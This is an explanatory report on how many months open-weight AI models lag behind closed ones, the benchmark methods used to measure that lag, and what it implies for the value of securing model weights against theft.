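# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what that means for the value of AI lab security

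## What does it mean to say that public models limit what security protects?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and others can use it only through a service, such as a chat website or a paid programming interface (API). The best closed models have been more capable than the best open-weight ones for several years, and most recent estimates put the open-weight models some months behind. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

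The lag affects how much AI laboratories should spend to keep their models from being stolen. Some people argue that if a model about as good as the stolen one will be free to download within months, then security protects only a months-long lead, and mainly benefits the few companies at the front.

### Weights and who holds them

A thief would take the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and encode what the model can do. The US research organisation RAND supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on weights because they embody everything expensive about a model. Training a leading model takes data, technical know-how and a great deal of computing. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years, and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's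 Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train. The resulting file is terabytes in size.

Anyone who wants the same weights without stealing them must assemble all those ingredients again, while someone who has a copy needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture, which is the structure of the model before training begins, is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

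A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, as Meta does with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek does with its own. People can download, inspect, modify and run such models on their own equipment (industry open letter on Microsoft's website, 2026), though the training data and code may stay secret. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, notes that a hospital or bank can run a model locally without sending confidential data to the developer, but that the developer is less likely to notice misuse because it doesn't receive that data. The developer also can't recall copies once people have downloaded them.

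Developers do not release every model they have, so the public frontier (the most capable closed models that customers can use at a given date) can lag behind the internal frontier (the most capable models that developers have, including unreleased ones). This gap became visible in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to a small group of partners. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* criticises that arrangement for leaving outsiders dependent on one company's account of the danger. A thief could steal a model's weights before its release, so RAND lists training, research and a laboratory's own internal use, alongside the public service, among the settings in which a developer has to protect weights.

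### What a thief can do

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on protecting AI laboratories from the most capable states. Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) describes three harms from the theft of a model's weights. The developer loses very expensive intellectual property, the thief can undo the safety training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer no longer has any say over who uses the model or for what. Other writers give longer lists of motives for theft, from selling the weights to another state to publishing them on principle.

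Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also do much of this. They can retrain it to stop refusing requests, run it unobserved and pass it on. RAND accepts that once a developer has made a model public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The argument about public models applies the same reasoning to a secured model when a different public model is about as good.

The argument applies to model weights, but labs also have algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run better models, which are vulnerable in different ways. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, notes that this knowledge sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. The report gives it a separate security scale. Publishing a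 model's weights does not publish the methods behind them, so an open-weight release that makes a stolen copy redundant may leave the developer's know-how as valuable as before.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale for weight security runs from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the attackers that a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs and more experienced hackers who attack at random, and SL2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort or pick their targets opportunistically. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, the kind that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Each level includes the measures of the levels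 below it, and RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights outside production use must also be kept on a network with no connection to the rest of the world. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of requirements developed with laboratories and government partners, is meant to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which its drafters think requires starting now on things like buildings and hardware. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3.

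### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case that public models limit what security protects goes like this:

1. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by some months.
2. A capability that someone steals today would therefore be free to download after those months.
3. So weight security protects at most that much exclusive use.
4. The period is short and shrinking.
5. So costly security mainly preserves a small advantage for a few developers.

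The argument is about the head start, meaning the period when a capability exists in closed models but in no open-weight one. Suppose a developer finishes and releases a closed model on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 July, so the head start is six months. A thief who copies the weights on 1 March gets four months with a capability that no open-weight model has. From July onwards, if the argument is right, the stolen copy is worth no more than the free one. A theft on the day of release would have yielded all six months, which is why the third premise includes the words "at most".

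Now suppose the developer had finished the model in the previous October and used it internally until the release. A theft on 1 October would have given the thief a nine-month lead, although the lag counted from the public release would still be six months. The ceiling in the third premise therefore depends on whether "the closed frontier" in the first premise includes internal models or only released ones.

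### Who has argued something like it

Alec Muffett makes the bluntest version of this argument in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, published on 30 January 2025, when people had just begun to run DeepSeek's R1 model at home. He quotes RAND's statement that protecting frontier models will become more important as they become more capable, and replies that it will become less important. He bases this on earlier attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and the copying of music and films, all of which he watched from close up.

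Muffett compares AI to Unix. AT&T owned Unix and let universities have the source code, which they needed for research, under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions and copied the code from hand to hand. This went on from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system with public source code, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out, though some survived in niches or inside other products. Muffett thinks AI is going the same way, only faster. He writes that in less than two years the world went from the first leak of a large technology company's model to people running a model with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers. He considers RAND's recommendations sound as ordinary corporate practice, and would treat a staff database that way, but useless for something as big as frontier weights. He thinks a developer does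 better to give its work away and stay ahead by moving fast.

Muffett argues by analogy and does not measure a lag. In his main example, Unix, the open replacement took around twenty years to arrive. That example can support the claim that a secret of this kind eventually loses its value, but it does not show how much the secret was worth to AT&T before then, and the dispute over AI models is largely about that interim period.

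RAND and Thiergart argue instead that weights need more protection as models grow more capable, because a thief can use those capabilities without restriction. Some people in AI safety go further and rank weight security above almost every other precaution, because the safeguards on a developer's own service can't restrict a careless or hostile group that has the model.

Other writers make individual steps of the argument. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, by Dave Banerjee, comes closest to stating its core, that frontier weights are not worth much on the margin if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. But Banerjee offers this as one reason to doubt that a thief could sell the weights for a high price, and he sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research.

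Some people who accept the first premise do not draw the conclusion. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), puts the best closed models about six months ahead of open-weight ones and finds this reassuring. If the closed models are under control, their developers have those months to warn everyone else and prepare before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Alexander also thinks the gap has held steady for several years and will probably continue to, which conflicts with the fourth premise's claim that it is shrinking.

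Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has reached a view close to the fifth premise by a different argument. In a letter that TIME reported in July 2024, he argued that keeping models closed would not work, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. If all models were closed, he argued, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while startups and universities would not. In this scenario, the few developers keep their advantage over everyone except the thief, because Zuckerberg assumes that the theft succeeds. Meta publishes open-weight models, so it has an obvious interest in the question. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

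Google DeepMind, which keeps its best models closed, makes a related argument in its safety policy. It called security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions have much less social value if others do not take them too (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company judge its protection of a dangerous model's weights adequate if that protection matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Like the third premise, this reasoning makes the value of guarding one model depend on how easily people can get a similar one elsewhere. But Google DeepMind draws the opposite practical lesson, that all frontier developers should raise their security together.

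### Which premises are empirical

Premise 1, that open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, and the second half of premise 4, that this period is shrinking, are empirical claims. People can settle both by measurement once they agree on what counts as one model matching another. Measurement alone can't settle whether the period is "short", because that depends on what someone could do with the capability in that time, and six months may be long enough for some purposes but not for others.

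Premise 2 is an inference from the measured lag, and it includes a forecast that a comparable model will later be free to download. Past lags show how long earlier capabilities took to become public. They will predict the next case only if some developer with a model near the frontier keeps publishing its weights, which is a commercial and political choice that could change. The inference also assumes that the later open-weight model will be as good as the stolen one at what the thief wanted it for. Two models with the same overall score may differ in their ability at hacking or biology.

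Getting from there to the ceiling on what security protects (premise 3) requires two assumptions. The first is that a thief gains nothing from stolen weights that someone who downloads an open model later would not also gain. The second is that security does not affect the lag. The second assumption is wrong if open-weight developers are behind partly because closed laboratories guard their models and methods. Weaker security would then shorten the lag, and its present length would partly result from the security whose value is in question.

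The last step (premise 5) combines facts with a value judgement. We can find out who holds the protected months and, at least roughly, how much of a burden it is to protect them. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage describes people who think that defending AI systems against sophisticated state attackers would slow research too much to be worth the effort, and he disagrees with them. Calling the advantage "small" requires weighing it against that burden and deciding whether it benefits only the developers who are ahead or also the people a thief might have harmed during the head start.

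## How can a lag between models be measured in months?

An analyst needs two things to say how many months an open-weight model is behind a closed one: a measure of capability and a rule for when one model has matched another. The usual measure is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or programming problems. Some analysts measure the lag on each benchmark separately, while others first combine many benchmarks into a single index.

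### Timing one score level at a time

In the threshold method, the analyst takes one benchmark and sets a series of score levels, such as 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. For each level, the analyst counts the months from the release of the first closed model that reaches it to the release of the first open-weight model that does. Each count is one measurement of the lag, and the analyst repeats the process over many levels and benchmarks.

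OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. On several benchmarks, it passed levels that no earlier model had reached. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which passed several of the same levels, on 20 January 2025. That is a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gets the same 130 days for R1 from a different score, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis computes to compare models over time.

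A single open-weight release can catch up with several closed releases at once, with a different lag behind each. On the general capability scale of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight model before R1 scored 133 and R1 scored just under 140. OpenAI had already passed 136 on 12 September with o1-mini, the smaller counterpart of o1-preview, and passed 142 on 17 December with the full o1 model. If we measure the lag at each whole point on the scale, R1 reached 134 to 136 after 130 days (4.3 months) and 137 to 139 after 34 days. The average lag across those six points is 82 days, or 2.7 months.

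Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the analyst also has to judge whether the first model on record to cross a level was plausibly the first that could have, and drop the level if not. When the same two models account for several levels on one benchmark, the analyst can count the pair once so that one big jump does not dominate the average.

### Looking back and looking forward

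The 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and R1 can be read as a lag in two ways. In January 2025 it was the backward-looking lag, the time since a closed model had first reached the level of the best open-weight one. It was also the forward-looking lag for September 2024, the time open-weight models would take to match the best closed model of that date. Nobody could have known the forward-looking lag until R1 came out.

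Someone deciding how well to guard a new model needs the forward-looking lag, because the argument about public models concerns how soon an equally good model will be freely available. Almost all published figures are backward-looking. They match the forward-looking lag only if the lag stays the same, and they are too low if it is growing. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) gives a similar warning with a chart of lags in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't measure how long open-weight models would need to reach that score.

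Direct measurements of the forward-looking lag come out too short if they leave out levels that no open-weight model has reached. Suppose closed models have passed five levels. Open-weight models matched three of them after three, four and five months, an average of four months. They have not yet matched the other two, which closed models passed seven and nine months ago. The lags for those two levels will be longer than seven and nine months, so the average over all five must be more than 5.6 months.

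This also distorts trends. A closed model released three months ago can only have contributed lags of three months or less, because any longer lags are still unfinished. If an analyst plots each finished lag at the closed model's release date, the line will bend downwards at its recent end even when nothing has changed. Plotting each lag at the open-weight model's release date avoids this and makes today's figure comparable with earlier ones. The drawback is that when open-weight models are slow to reach a level, that lag doesn't enter the figures until they reach it.

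Extending a line of past lags into the future is riskier still. In mid-2026, Doubleword's tongue-in-cheek blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on one index and projected that they would reach zero on about that date. The post acknowledged that this was only one benchmark. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

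### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Early models score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%, and at either end a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that the score of a model m on a benchmark b follows

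score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when α_b(C_m − D_b) is 1, and 95% when it is 3.

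Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI set the public scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. According to its *Included benchmarks*, the index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

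Epoch AI refits all its scores when new results come in, so old scores change. In the data for its analysis of January to May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. In data from September, they scored 161.7 and 151.0, so the gap had grown from about 8 points to almost 11.

The index also reduces every ability to one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities, including scientific knowledge and carrying out tasks as an agent, and the lag may differ between them.

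The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a related method when it evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in order to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the one-parameter version that it chose, the probability p that a model solves a task is

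p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same function as before. Difficulty is the one parameter each task has. There is no slope, and the formula applies to individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI works with scores on whole benchmarks.

Under this formula, the odds of solving a task (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in θ multiplies the odds by the same factor for every task. CAISI rescales θ so that an extra 200 points triples the odds. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. A model 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1 and solves it 75% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 25% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, a gap of 199 points.

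CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, from mathematics to software engineering, and plots leading models' scores against their release dates. It measures the lag as the horizontal distance between two trend lines. Exams usually have many students and a moderate number of questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and a great many tasks, and the models' abilities may cluster. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, cite these differences as a reason to check whether the standard estimation tools still work.

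### What counts as a match

Given an index, the simplest rule is to find the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model. Raschka and yaroslavvb both do this. But scores are estimates, so a closed model that is ahead by a fraction of a point may not be better.

Epoch AI allows for this by randomly resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. If the open-weight model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these reruns, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. This lenient rule gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the same data gave a lag of six months.

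Epoch AI's earlier analysis, from October 2025, used a similar allowance for error. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. It averaged over score levels, whereas the 2026 analysis averages over days, so a small difference between their results doesn't necessarily mean that the lag has changed.

### Why months and points can disagree

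On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines and the capability gap is the vertical distance. If the closed line rises at a steady pace, the two are related by

capability gap = lag × pace of progress

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points and an average lag of four months, which together imply a pace of 2 points a month. If the pace doubled to 4 points a month and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. To keep it at 8 points, they would have to halve the lag to two months. If they cut the lag to three months, the gap would be 12 points, so they would be catching up in months but falling further behind in points.

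Two points a month is 24 a year, much faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the frontier since September 2024. Most of the difference comes from the lenient rule for a match. Under the stricter rule the lag is six months, so a gap of 8 points implies 16 points a year, close to the measured trend. Before reasoning models arrived, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year. A constant six-month lag would therefore have meant a gap of 3 points then and 7 points since.

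The lag in months limits a thief's head start, and the gap in index points measures how much better the stolen model is than a free one. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that conversion, a model that is 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

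### The date and the groups compared

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days even though neither model had changed. A backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

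Lags measured on release days therefore show open-weight models when they are least far behind. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, and each was 60 days behind when it came out, every release-day lag would be 60 days. But the lag would grow to 150 days before each new release and average about 105. A theft can happen on any day, so the daily average is more relevant to security.

The release date can be ambiguous, because some developers offer a model as a service before they publish its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the British and American government testing bodies' joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI's data lists the model under the earlier date, while Raschka counts from the day the weights become public. For Kimi K3, this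 choice can shift the lag by up to 11 days.

The measured lag also depends on which models the analyst compares. On 3 December, the measure that put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares American with Chinese models rather than closed with open-weight ones. So does an Epoch AI analysis that found an average lag of seven months since 2023. The two kinds of comparison overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but they differ because Alibaba, for one, keeps some of its best models closed, and some American companies publish weights.

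### Errors that shorten or lengthen the lag

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model for the kinds of task that well-known benchmarks contain. Both raise a model's score more than its ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

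CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that the choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, the model looked about as good as American models two months old. CAISI, whose suite includes tests that are not public, put it about eight months behind. The model scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44% against 60%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions, so there is no sign that DeepSeek misreported that score. The gap between the two estimates seems to come from the tests each side used, and CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results. One possible reason the model did better on the public tests is that it was trained on their questions. Another is that PortBench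 tests a different skill, and that the science questions have become too easy to separate good models.

On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, relying on the public tasks would instead make the lag look longer. The benchmark has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. On average, OpenAI's models scored 8.4 percentage points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, Anthropic's scored 4.8 points higher and open-source models scored 3.8 points higher. Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse on the public tasks. The paper covers few models and treats these differences as a reason to keep checking, not as proof that anyone trained on the answers.

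Self-reported scores can also distort the measured lag, because developers can choose the benchmarks and settings that flatter their model. Closed and open-weight developers both do this, so the lag comes out too short or too long depending on whose figures an index relies on more. Epoch AI tries to reduce this distortion by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good.

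Poor hosting makes the lag look too long. Testers with private questions often run open-weight models through an outside company that promises not to keep the data. These companies may compress the weights to save money or convert them to another format. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that such changes can especially easily break a model's use of software tools. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found large differences in scores when it tested the same open-weight models with different hosts. A closed model usually runs on equipment its developer has set up, so it rarely has this problem. Private tests, which guard against leaked questions, are therefore the most exposed to bad hosting. CAISI avoided the problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it controlled, with the developer's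 recommended settings.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, especially the scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences like these make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder reports that changing the scaffold on one programming benchmark moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Testers also cap how many tokens a model may use on a task. A cap disadvantages whichever model needs more tokens, so it can make the measured lag too long or too short. CAISI used the same scaffolds and token caps for every model, which makes the comparison fair under those conditions but does not show what each model could do with more tokens.

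Luck lengthens the measured lag when analysts test more closed models than open-weight ones, because the first model to cross a level has often had a slightly lucky run. Suppose each of several models just below a level has a 10% chance of crossing it by luck. The chance that at least one crosses is 65% if analysts test ten closed models, but 19% if they test two open-weight models. The recorded date when closed models first cross the level will then tend to be too early. An index that combines many results is less affected than a single benchmark.

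Missing models can make the lag look too long or too short. If nobody tests the first open-weight model to reach a level, the lag is measured to a later model and looks too long. Epoch AI said in October 2025 that its latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because several new open-weight models did not yet have enough results for a score. Missing closed models make the lag look too short, and these methods always leave out unreleased models. They all measure the lag behind the public frontier, so the lag behind the internal frontier is at least as long and usually longer.

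## How far behind are open-weight models, and is the lag shrinking?

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the public frontier. The lowest estimate is about six weeks, for one model on one popular index, and the highest is eight to ten months, on tests with unpublished questions. The trend since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, is less clear. The lag has shrunk, held steady or grown, depending on the tests.

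Part of the drop in the estimated lag, from a year to about three months, comes from a change of method. In November 2024 Ben Cottier, the lead researcher on a report by Epoch AI, told TIME that the best open models were about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI later used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found an average lag of only 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025. It rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of summer 2024.

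### The estimates side by side

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new generation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

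The blogger scaling01 placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), the Doubleword post that projected a lag of zero for December 2026, also gives a broader average over 18 tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, followed its work on DeepSeek V4 Pro with *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Timing each score level separately on 17 benchmarks gives a much longer lag for the eight private tests than for the nine public ones.

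| Estimate | Data | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average; 7 points |
| Level-by-level timing, 2026 | 17 benchmarks, to about April 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 with a stricter rule for a match; 8 points |
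| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 tests from Artificial Analysis | Just under 5 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models, four fields | About 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 against American models, two indices | 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, 4.4 to 5.3 on ECI |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
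| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, leading releases since 2024 | About 2 to 6 months at release; 93 days on 3 December |

These figures describe the largest open-weight models, which are far too big for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models that run on consumer graphics processors matched the frontier within a year or less, so someone with only a home computer has a longer wait than the table suggests.

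### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated lag for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, varies widely with the index used. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind. On the Progress Index, which the same testing firm produces for comparisons over time, Raschka found a lag of 95 days, or 3.1 months. The choice of release date explains at most 11 days of the difference between these two estimates. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite of four agent tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model.

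The indices measure different things. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index by weight. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers ECI for general capability. Moonshot's own announcement had a similar emphasis, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks testing vision or agent work and none testing long documents, hacking or biology. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Fable 5 on 12.

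On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. In the same week, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with the web page results. Both results can be right, because a model can lead in one skill and be more than half a year behind in another.

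Developers choose which results to publish, and this can move the estimate by months. DeepSeek's selection put V4 Pro two months behind, while CAISI's suite put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The scores on CAISI's nine tests show where the difference comes from:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
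| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |

V4 Pro matches or beats the American model on mathematics and science questions but falls well short on three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. Two of the three, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use private questions, which fits the suspicion that developers train on public ones. But the third uses public hacking challenges, so private questions can't be the whole explanation. The three tests also differ from exam questions in the skills they require, such as working through a long task with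 tools or finding an unfamiliar rule.

CAISI also weights its five fields equally, which makes V4 Pro look further behind Opus 4.6 than a simple average over the nine tests would. Mathematics has three of those tests, on which most leading models now score above 90%, while hacking and abstract reasoning have one each in this comparison.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai placed the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within the previous two months. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar, on average across all the fields it tested, to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

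The set of 17 benchmarks allows a broader comparison of public and private tests, with about 110 measured lags. Lags on the private tests come out nearly twice as long. This is probably the best evidence that public tests flatter open-weight models, although three things weaken it:

- All three of the tests that count as "reasoning" are private, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the skill.
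- Closed developers have had more access to some of the private questions. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, for example. That could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the lag.
- The public set includes older tests for which many scores come from the developers themselves.

Analysts can also disagree about what counts as a match. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0), a model more than eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older. An analyst who looks for an older model with a similar score can choose GPT-5 and report a lag of eight months. One who looks for the first time a closed model scored at least as high will report five months or a little more.

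The estimates differ even more for R1. By other methods, R1 matched o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview's release, but Cloutier and colleagues found it still 12.1 points behind on their own composite score. On that measure, the gap closed only with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

Benchmarks of every kind may understate the lag in practical work. In Mozilla's summary, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model, which anyone who downloaded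 stolen weights would also lack.

### The trend since DeepSeek-R1

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because old tests stop distinguishing between good models. In the first era, when developers mainly made models bigger, open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the era of reasoning models, they took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

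Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a halving with each era. That is about right for Opus 4.5, but for GPT-5.2 the wait fell by less than a third. Three eras are also few data points for a trend, and they chose the tests partly by taste. They also see a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and jumps ahead, and the others then work out how it was done, so a short lag late in one era does not rule out a long one at the start of the next.

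Raschka's figures show either a shrinking or a flat lag, depending on which model the series starts with. R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, so the lag has halved since R1. But Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, so a series that starts there rises and then returns to about the same level.

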